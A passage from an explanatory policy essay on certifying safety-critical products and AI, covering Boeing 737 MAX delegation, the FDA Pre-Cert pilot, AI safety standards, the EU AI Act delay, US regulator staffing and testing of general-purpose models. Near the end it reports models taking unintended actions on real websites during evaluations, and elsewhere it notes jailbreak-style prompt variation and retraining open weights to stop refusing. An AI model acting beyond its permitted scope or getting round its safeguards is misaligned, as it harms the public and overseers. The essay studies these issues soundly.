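| March 2016 | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far | Flight-test staff knew of the wider range, but Boeing did not point out the change to certification engineers |
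| Later in 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate did not tell the FAA |

Hours after approving the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not know about the redesign. Late in the process, the FAA delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing, though it had originally kept that decision for itself. The FAA's certification engineers did not review the system in detail until after the Lion Air crash.

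The checks were also weaker because Boeing wrongly assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault within four seconds. Boeing therefore gave the fault a less serious rating, so MCAS did not undergo a more demanding assessment.

In a 2016 company survey of Boeing's delegates, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, was less critical of delegation. It found that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

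Invented numbers show why the regulator's own knowledge matters so much. Suppose that delegates find 90% of dangerous faults but report only 60% of those, so the FAA hears about 54% of all the faults. If its engineers study the design themselves and find 60% of the rest, the total is

54% + (0.6 × 46%) ≈ 82%.

If they see only what the delegates show them, and find 10% of the rest, the total falls to about 59%. Machine learning makes this situation more likely, because the regulator depends more on the maker's account of its data and tests.

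Staff shortages probably made matters worse. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, while Boeing had roughly 1,500 delegates. According to the international review, shortages may have left too few specialists on the MAX, and some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of important parts of the plane.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with delegates, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) adds that the law forbids companies from putting undue pressure on delegates. The law also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to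 make full use of delegation.

These changes address the pressure on delegates better than they address the certification process itself. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations are still listed as open. One concerns the rule for modified aircraft, which let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design. The international review found that this rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects.

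The FAA also took back Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly and matches the approved design. In January 2024, a panel still blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, even though the FAA was issuing the MAX certificates itself.

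In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that quality findings over eight months were comparable whether the FAA or Boeing did the work, and Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The comparison was useful because both groups inspected the same types of aircraft, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The comparison tested how well Boeing built aircraft, not whether its delegates would report a dangerous design. The FAA had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025, before the comparison began.

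### Approving the company instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began testing a different way to save reviewers' time. Its Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, explored whether the agency could assess a software company once and then review its individual products more lightly. The company would have to show a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and monitor its products after release. The nine participants included Apple, Samsung and Roche.

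The FDA interviewed the companies' engineers and managers and looked at how the companies handled complaints, defects and updates. It collected 250 possible performance measures. Reviewers then compared applications containing these appraisals of the companies with ordinary applications for the same devices, which still went through normal review.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives several legal reasons why the approach was impractical:

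- **Few companies.** Collecting the same information from ten or more organisations generally requires approval from the Office of Management and Budget, so the FDA stopped at nine.
- **Few devices.** The FDA could formally use the approach only through De Novo review, the route for new kinds of device, and few of the participants' products qualified.
- **Effects on other companies.** Rules from a De Novo review also bind later devices of the same kind, so the FDA could not limit rules written for the pilot to the companies taking part.
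- **No power to demand extra data.** Participants volunteered information that the law did not require, and the FDA struggled to make it comparable.

The FDA concluded that it needed new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who felt vindicated after warning early on that the agency lacked the legal authority.

A new law would not have solved everything. The FDA found that a company appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even which low-risk devices needed only an appraisal. Good engineers can still build a program that misses tumours in patients unlike those in its training data. The early appraisals also lacked preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

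A company can also change after its appraisal. One participant, Pear Therapeutics, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and a bankrupt company may be unable to monitor its products. Under the UN's driving rules, an assessor examines both the maker's safety management and the vehicle, which is a more cautious use of company audits.

### Who writes the technical standards

Reviewers would find it easier to keep up if they did not have to settle what good evidence looks like for every product. Technical standards do some of this work. Several cover AI or automated systems that could injure people:

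| Standard | What it covers | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (2020) | What the safety case for an autonomous product should address | UL Standards & Engagement, an American non-profit organisation |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Dangers in a vehicle when nothing has broken | ISO, the International Organization for Standardization |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Data, training, testing and monitoring of AI in road vehicles | ISO |
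| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | How AI fits with functional safety in any industry | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission |

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for functional safety, which means preventing harm from malfunctions such as a failed brake sensor. But a camera that is working properly can still miss a pedestrian against a low sun, and a later standard, ISO 21448, covers this sort of failure. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger it, then improve the system or restrict its use. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

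ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to the AI itself, for example to whether the training images include enough pedestrians at dusk. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should cover and mistakes to avoid, but sets no pass mark for driving. It mainly helps developers avoid oversights, such as the failure of Uber's designers to consider pedestrians away from crosswalks.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI techniques by whether existing safety standards can cover them, can cover them with additional methods, or cannot cover them. It is a technical report and contains no requirements. The joint committee behind it has been preparing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

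Committees of experts write these standards, and most of the experts work for manufacturers, suppliers, testing companies or universities. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. At ISO, national standards bodies vote on the committees' drafts. Employers generally pay for their experts' time, so large companies can send more people than consumer groups or start-ups can. Industry experts bring knowledge that regulators lack, but they may favour requirements that their employers' products already meet. Committees also need broad agreement, which slows the work and can lead to vague wording.

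### Why Europe postponed its rules

The EU AI Act depends heavily on harmonised standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It cited the missing standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

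These shortages made each other worse. Without harmonised standards or specifications from the Commission, the maker of a face recognition system needs a notified body to assess it, but that body has no agreed standard to check against. The body also can't start until a national authority has confirmed that it is competent to assess AI.

The EU has already had too few notified bodies to certify medical devices on time. Stricter device rules took effect in 2021, and every notified body had to qualify again. In 2023, so many manufacturers were still waiting for certificates that the EU extended the transition to 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for others, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals. Many of the same bodies will have to check medical AI.

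The amended Act was in force by 29 July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometrics, policing and power supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

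Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't prepare for requirements that nobody has explained in detail. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses were worried about the 2026 deadline for this reason. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the aim is to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin. A careful company that paid for an assessment before the relevant standard came out might have to repeat it afterward.

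Opponents object that the public loses protection because institutions missed their own deadlines. In November 2025 European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, joined more than a hundred other organisations in condemning the wider package as a rollback of rights. The delay also lasts longer for some products, because systems already on sale before the new date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their makers substantially modify them. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same model can be exempt too, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

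The delay is easier to defend for medical AI than for software that balances a power grid. Notified bodies already examine most medical AI under the device rules, while grid software may have no comparable check. Legislators could have kept the original date for duties that depend less on technical standards, such as keeping logs and giving users clear instructions.

The Omnibus should reduce the work as well as postpone it. Orrick explains that the Commission must ask for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that companies need to follow only one set. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. But the Commission's AI Office will have more to check, because it will handle conformity assessments, with some exceptions, for systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose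 model inside them.

### Fewer staff at NHTSA and the FDA

American regulators have taken on more AI while losing staff. NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 the year before, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the staff were accepting the government's financial incentives to resign. Losing a quarter of the 2024 total would leave about 600 employees, fewer than in 2023.

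Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees. But an agency that offers people money to leave has limited control over who accepts, and engineers who understand automated driving can easily find work in industry.

NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year on automated driving and driver assistance, or roughly 36 every working day. Most describe minor crashes, but staff have to find the few that reveal a fault. The agency also handles about a thousand recalls a year across the car industry and is trying to write its first standards for how automated systems drive. In 2023, before the staff departures, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA was missing its own deadlines for defect investigations.

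The FDA is much larger, but it also regulates drugs and much of the food supply. In spring 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the FDA's nearly 20,000 employees. It said the cut would spare inspectors and the people who review drugs, devices and food. But a few weeks earlier, the FDA had dismissed some device reviewers, including AI specialists, and then asked many of them to return.

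From 2023 to 2025 the FDA authorised about five AI devices a week, along with thousands of other devices. If it accepts less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring, some of the work will come after release instead. Suppose it received a report on each of 1,500 AI devices every three months, and a reviewer needed a day to read one. Reading the 6,000 reports a year would take about 27 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent investigating problems.

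The FDA could afford 27 people, but they would need to understand both medicine and machine learning, and AI companies can pay people with those skills far more. Device makers' fees fund part of the FDA's review work, and Congress has to renew the fee agreement by the end of September 2027. Congress could use the renewal to pay for monitoring staff before the FDA starts to rely on monitoring.

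## Can product certification be applied to general-purpose AI models?

An FDA reviewer assessing a stroke program knows what the program is meant to do. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, because its users decide what to do with it. One person may ask it to repair a spreadsheet, and another may ask about chest pain.

Certifiers therefore have no operational design domain to test within. Suppose that people ask a model about 10,000 topics, and that on one of them it answers one question in 100 dangerously. If testers spread 100,000 questions evenly over the topics, ten fall on that topic, and there is a 90% chance that all ten answers are safe. If the public then asks 100,000 questions a day about it, about 1,000 answers a day will be dangerous. A model's answer can also depend on how a request is worded. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the format of harmful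 requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Testers can ask each question in several ways, but that multiplies the number of tests.

Certifiers have little time to review a general-purpose AI model. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application. AI developers release new versions every few months, so a model under review for that long would probably have successors before anyone could use it.

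A developer can withdraw a bad model only while it controls the weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, existing copies would have kept working, and their owners could have retrained them to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing weights cannot be undone, which strengthens the case for testing models first.

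### Licences, published promises or product rules

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The bill has not become law.

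The argument for licensing is strongest for harms that nobody can undo or pay for. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model, the damage could exceed what its developer could pay, and a recall would not take back the instructions the model had given. Critics answer that licensing would favour large companies and that an American licence would not stop anyone from downloading a model published abroad.

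Supporters of published safety frameworks accept that nobody yet knows what a licensing exam should contain. They want each developer to explain how it tests for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Developers that break these commitments then face legal penalties, and incident reports help to show which precautions work. This approach doesn't delay releases, and legislators can later turn the best practices into common rules. But developers set their own standards, and a disaster may be the first sign that a standard was too low.

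A third group would regulate only the finished product, because the danger depends on the use. An error that might only spoil a recipe can kill if it occurs in an insulin dose. A medical device has a stated use, so the FDA can choose a suitable test for it. This reasoning is sound for devices, provided their makers can find out enough about the models inside them. But the approach would not protect a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot about insulin, or the victims of a criminal who asks one for help with a cyberattack.

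*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes extending product approval to every high-risk use. Regulators would authorise a deployment, meaning a particular model doing a particular job in a particular country under stated human controls. They would score it from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and refuse it if any score fell below the limit. High accuracy therefore couldn't make up for a missing off switch. But there is no agreed way to score alignment. The paper also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires that score to be high, so the formula needs correcting.

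Rules for models and rules for products mostly deal with different harms, so a government could reasonably have both. Only a check on the model itself can address weapons and cyberattacks, while medical regulators can better handle a wrong insulin dose.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a general-purpose model:

| Law | Before or at release | After release | Can anyone refuse permission? |
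|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, notice to the European Commission, testing and risk reduction | Serious-incident reports; continued risk management | Not in advance, but the Commission can later order a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; public report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days | No |
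| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in New York | Incident reports within 72 hours; annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter has developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, generally by the time of release. The office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. Developers must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical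 infrastructure, and within ten days if someone dies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports.

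The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Illinois has a similar rule. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and contains nothing about whether the model is safe. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier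 version than the one the governor signed, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement but gives the state no power to reject one because the model is dangerous.

The laws also cover less than their names suggest. Under the Illinois law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations.

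Illinois adds an annual audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, can have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there.

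The audit also checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise little. Publication counters this somewhat, since journalists and rivals can compare frameworks. A company that changes its framework must also explain why within 30 days. The fines are a weak incentive because the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

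### Testing by the US government

Federal officials already test models before release, but only if developers agree. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Any resulting changes to the product are voluntary.

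President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June. His order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "trusted partners", who get it before the public so they can protect critical infrastructure. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

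This staged rollout helps cybersecurity because defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. Even a voluntary review can favour established companies if only they know what it involves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

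The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

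The June directive used export controls to block a model, which showed that officials can do so without a licensing law. It came less than a month after the order that disclaimed mandatory permission. Anthropic said the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. As the company understood it, the government then acted on a narrow method that involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases.

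That account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government didn't publish its evidence. But testing before launch had plainly not settled what result would justify keeping the model on sale. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls about two weeks later and that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. The company also says it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and open process. The episode is a good argument for such a law, because the government had no published standard when it refused the model.

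### What carries over from aircraft and medicines

The independent testing used in product certification carries over fairly well to general-purpose AI models, because an outside tester can find a dangerous answer without knowing what the model's weights mean. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that their testers are mostly technically skilled adults, who may not anticipate how a child will use it. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell want outside experts to test models for users of different ages and to keep testing after release. They overstate the precedent when they write that aviation rejects manufacturers' own attestations, since Boeing's employees approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf,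 but their argument doesn't depend on this claim.

Incident reports can also be used for general-purpose models, but they have the same weaknesses as they do for cars. Williams and Scurrell cite counts of AI incidents rising from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Use grew quickly over the same period, so the counts can't show whether models became more dangerous, just as crash totals mean little without mileage. The state laws won't add much information about ordinary injuries, because they require reports only of very serious events. The Illinois text also exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides only for anonymised summaries, starting in 2029.

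Levy and Perl find that no major AI framework has a counterpart to aviation's permitted failure rates. Deriving one the way aviation regulators did would be hard, because AI has no comparable record of past accidents and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions to divide the risk among.

Deliberate misuse is another difficulty. Aircraft faults are accidental, but an attacker may try thousands of prompts until one works and then share it. A model that refuses 999,999 out of a million random requests is therefore not safe if criminals can find the one it doesn't refuse. Levy and Perl designed their certificate for accidental errors and exclude malicious attacks.

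Drug regulation offers a partial answer to the problem of unlimited uses. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to treat conditions the FDA never reviewed it for, including uses that nobody has tested. But a doctor decides whether such a use makes sense, and a chatbot's user often has no comparable expert to ask.

Anthropic's defence of Fable also resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices. The company said other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. That is a fair reply to the claim that a release adds a new danger, but if regulators always accepted it, each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. The Illinois text partly avoids this problem because it excludes risks from public information only if people can get that information from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

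There is also no agreed test. Officials have good reason to keep the questions in a cyberattack test secret, since both attackers and models could learn from them. They could still publish the topics, the pass mark and the rules for appeal, as examiners do for doctors. Whoever runs the tests must also keep them from affecting outside systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, which shows that testing can itself expose the public to harm.
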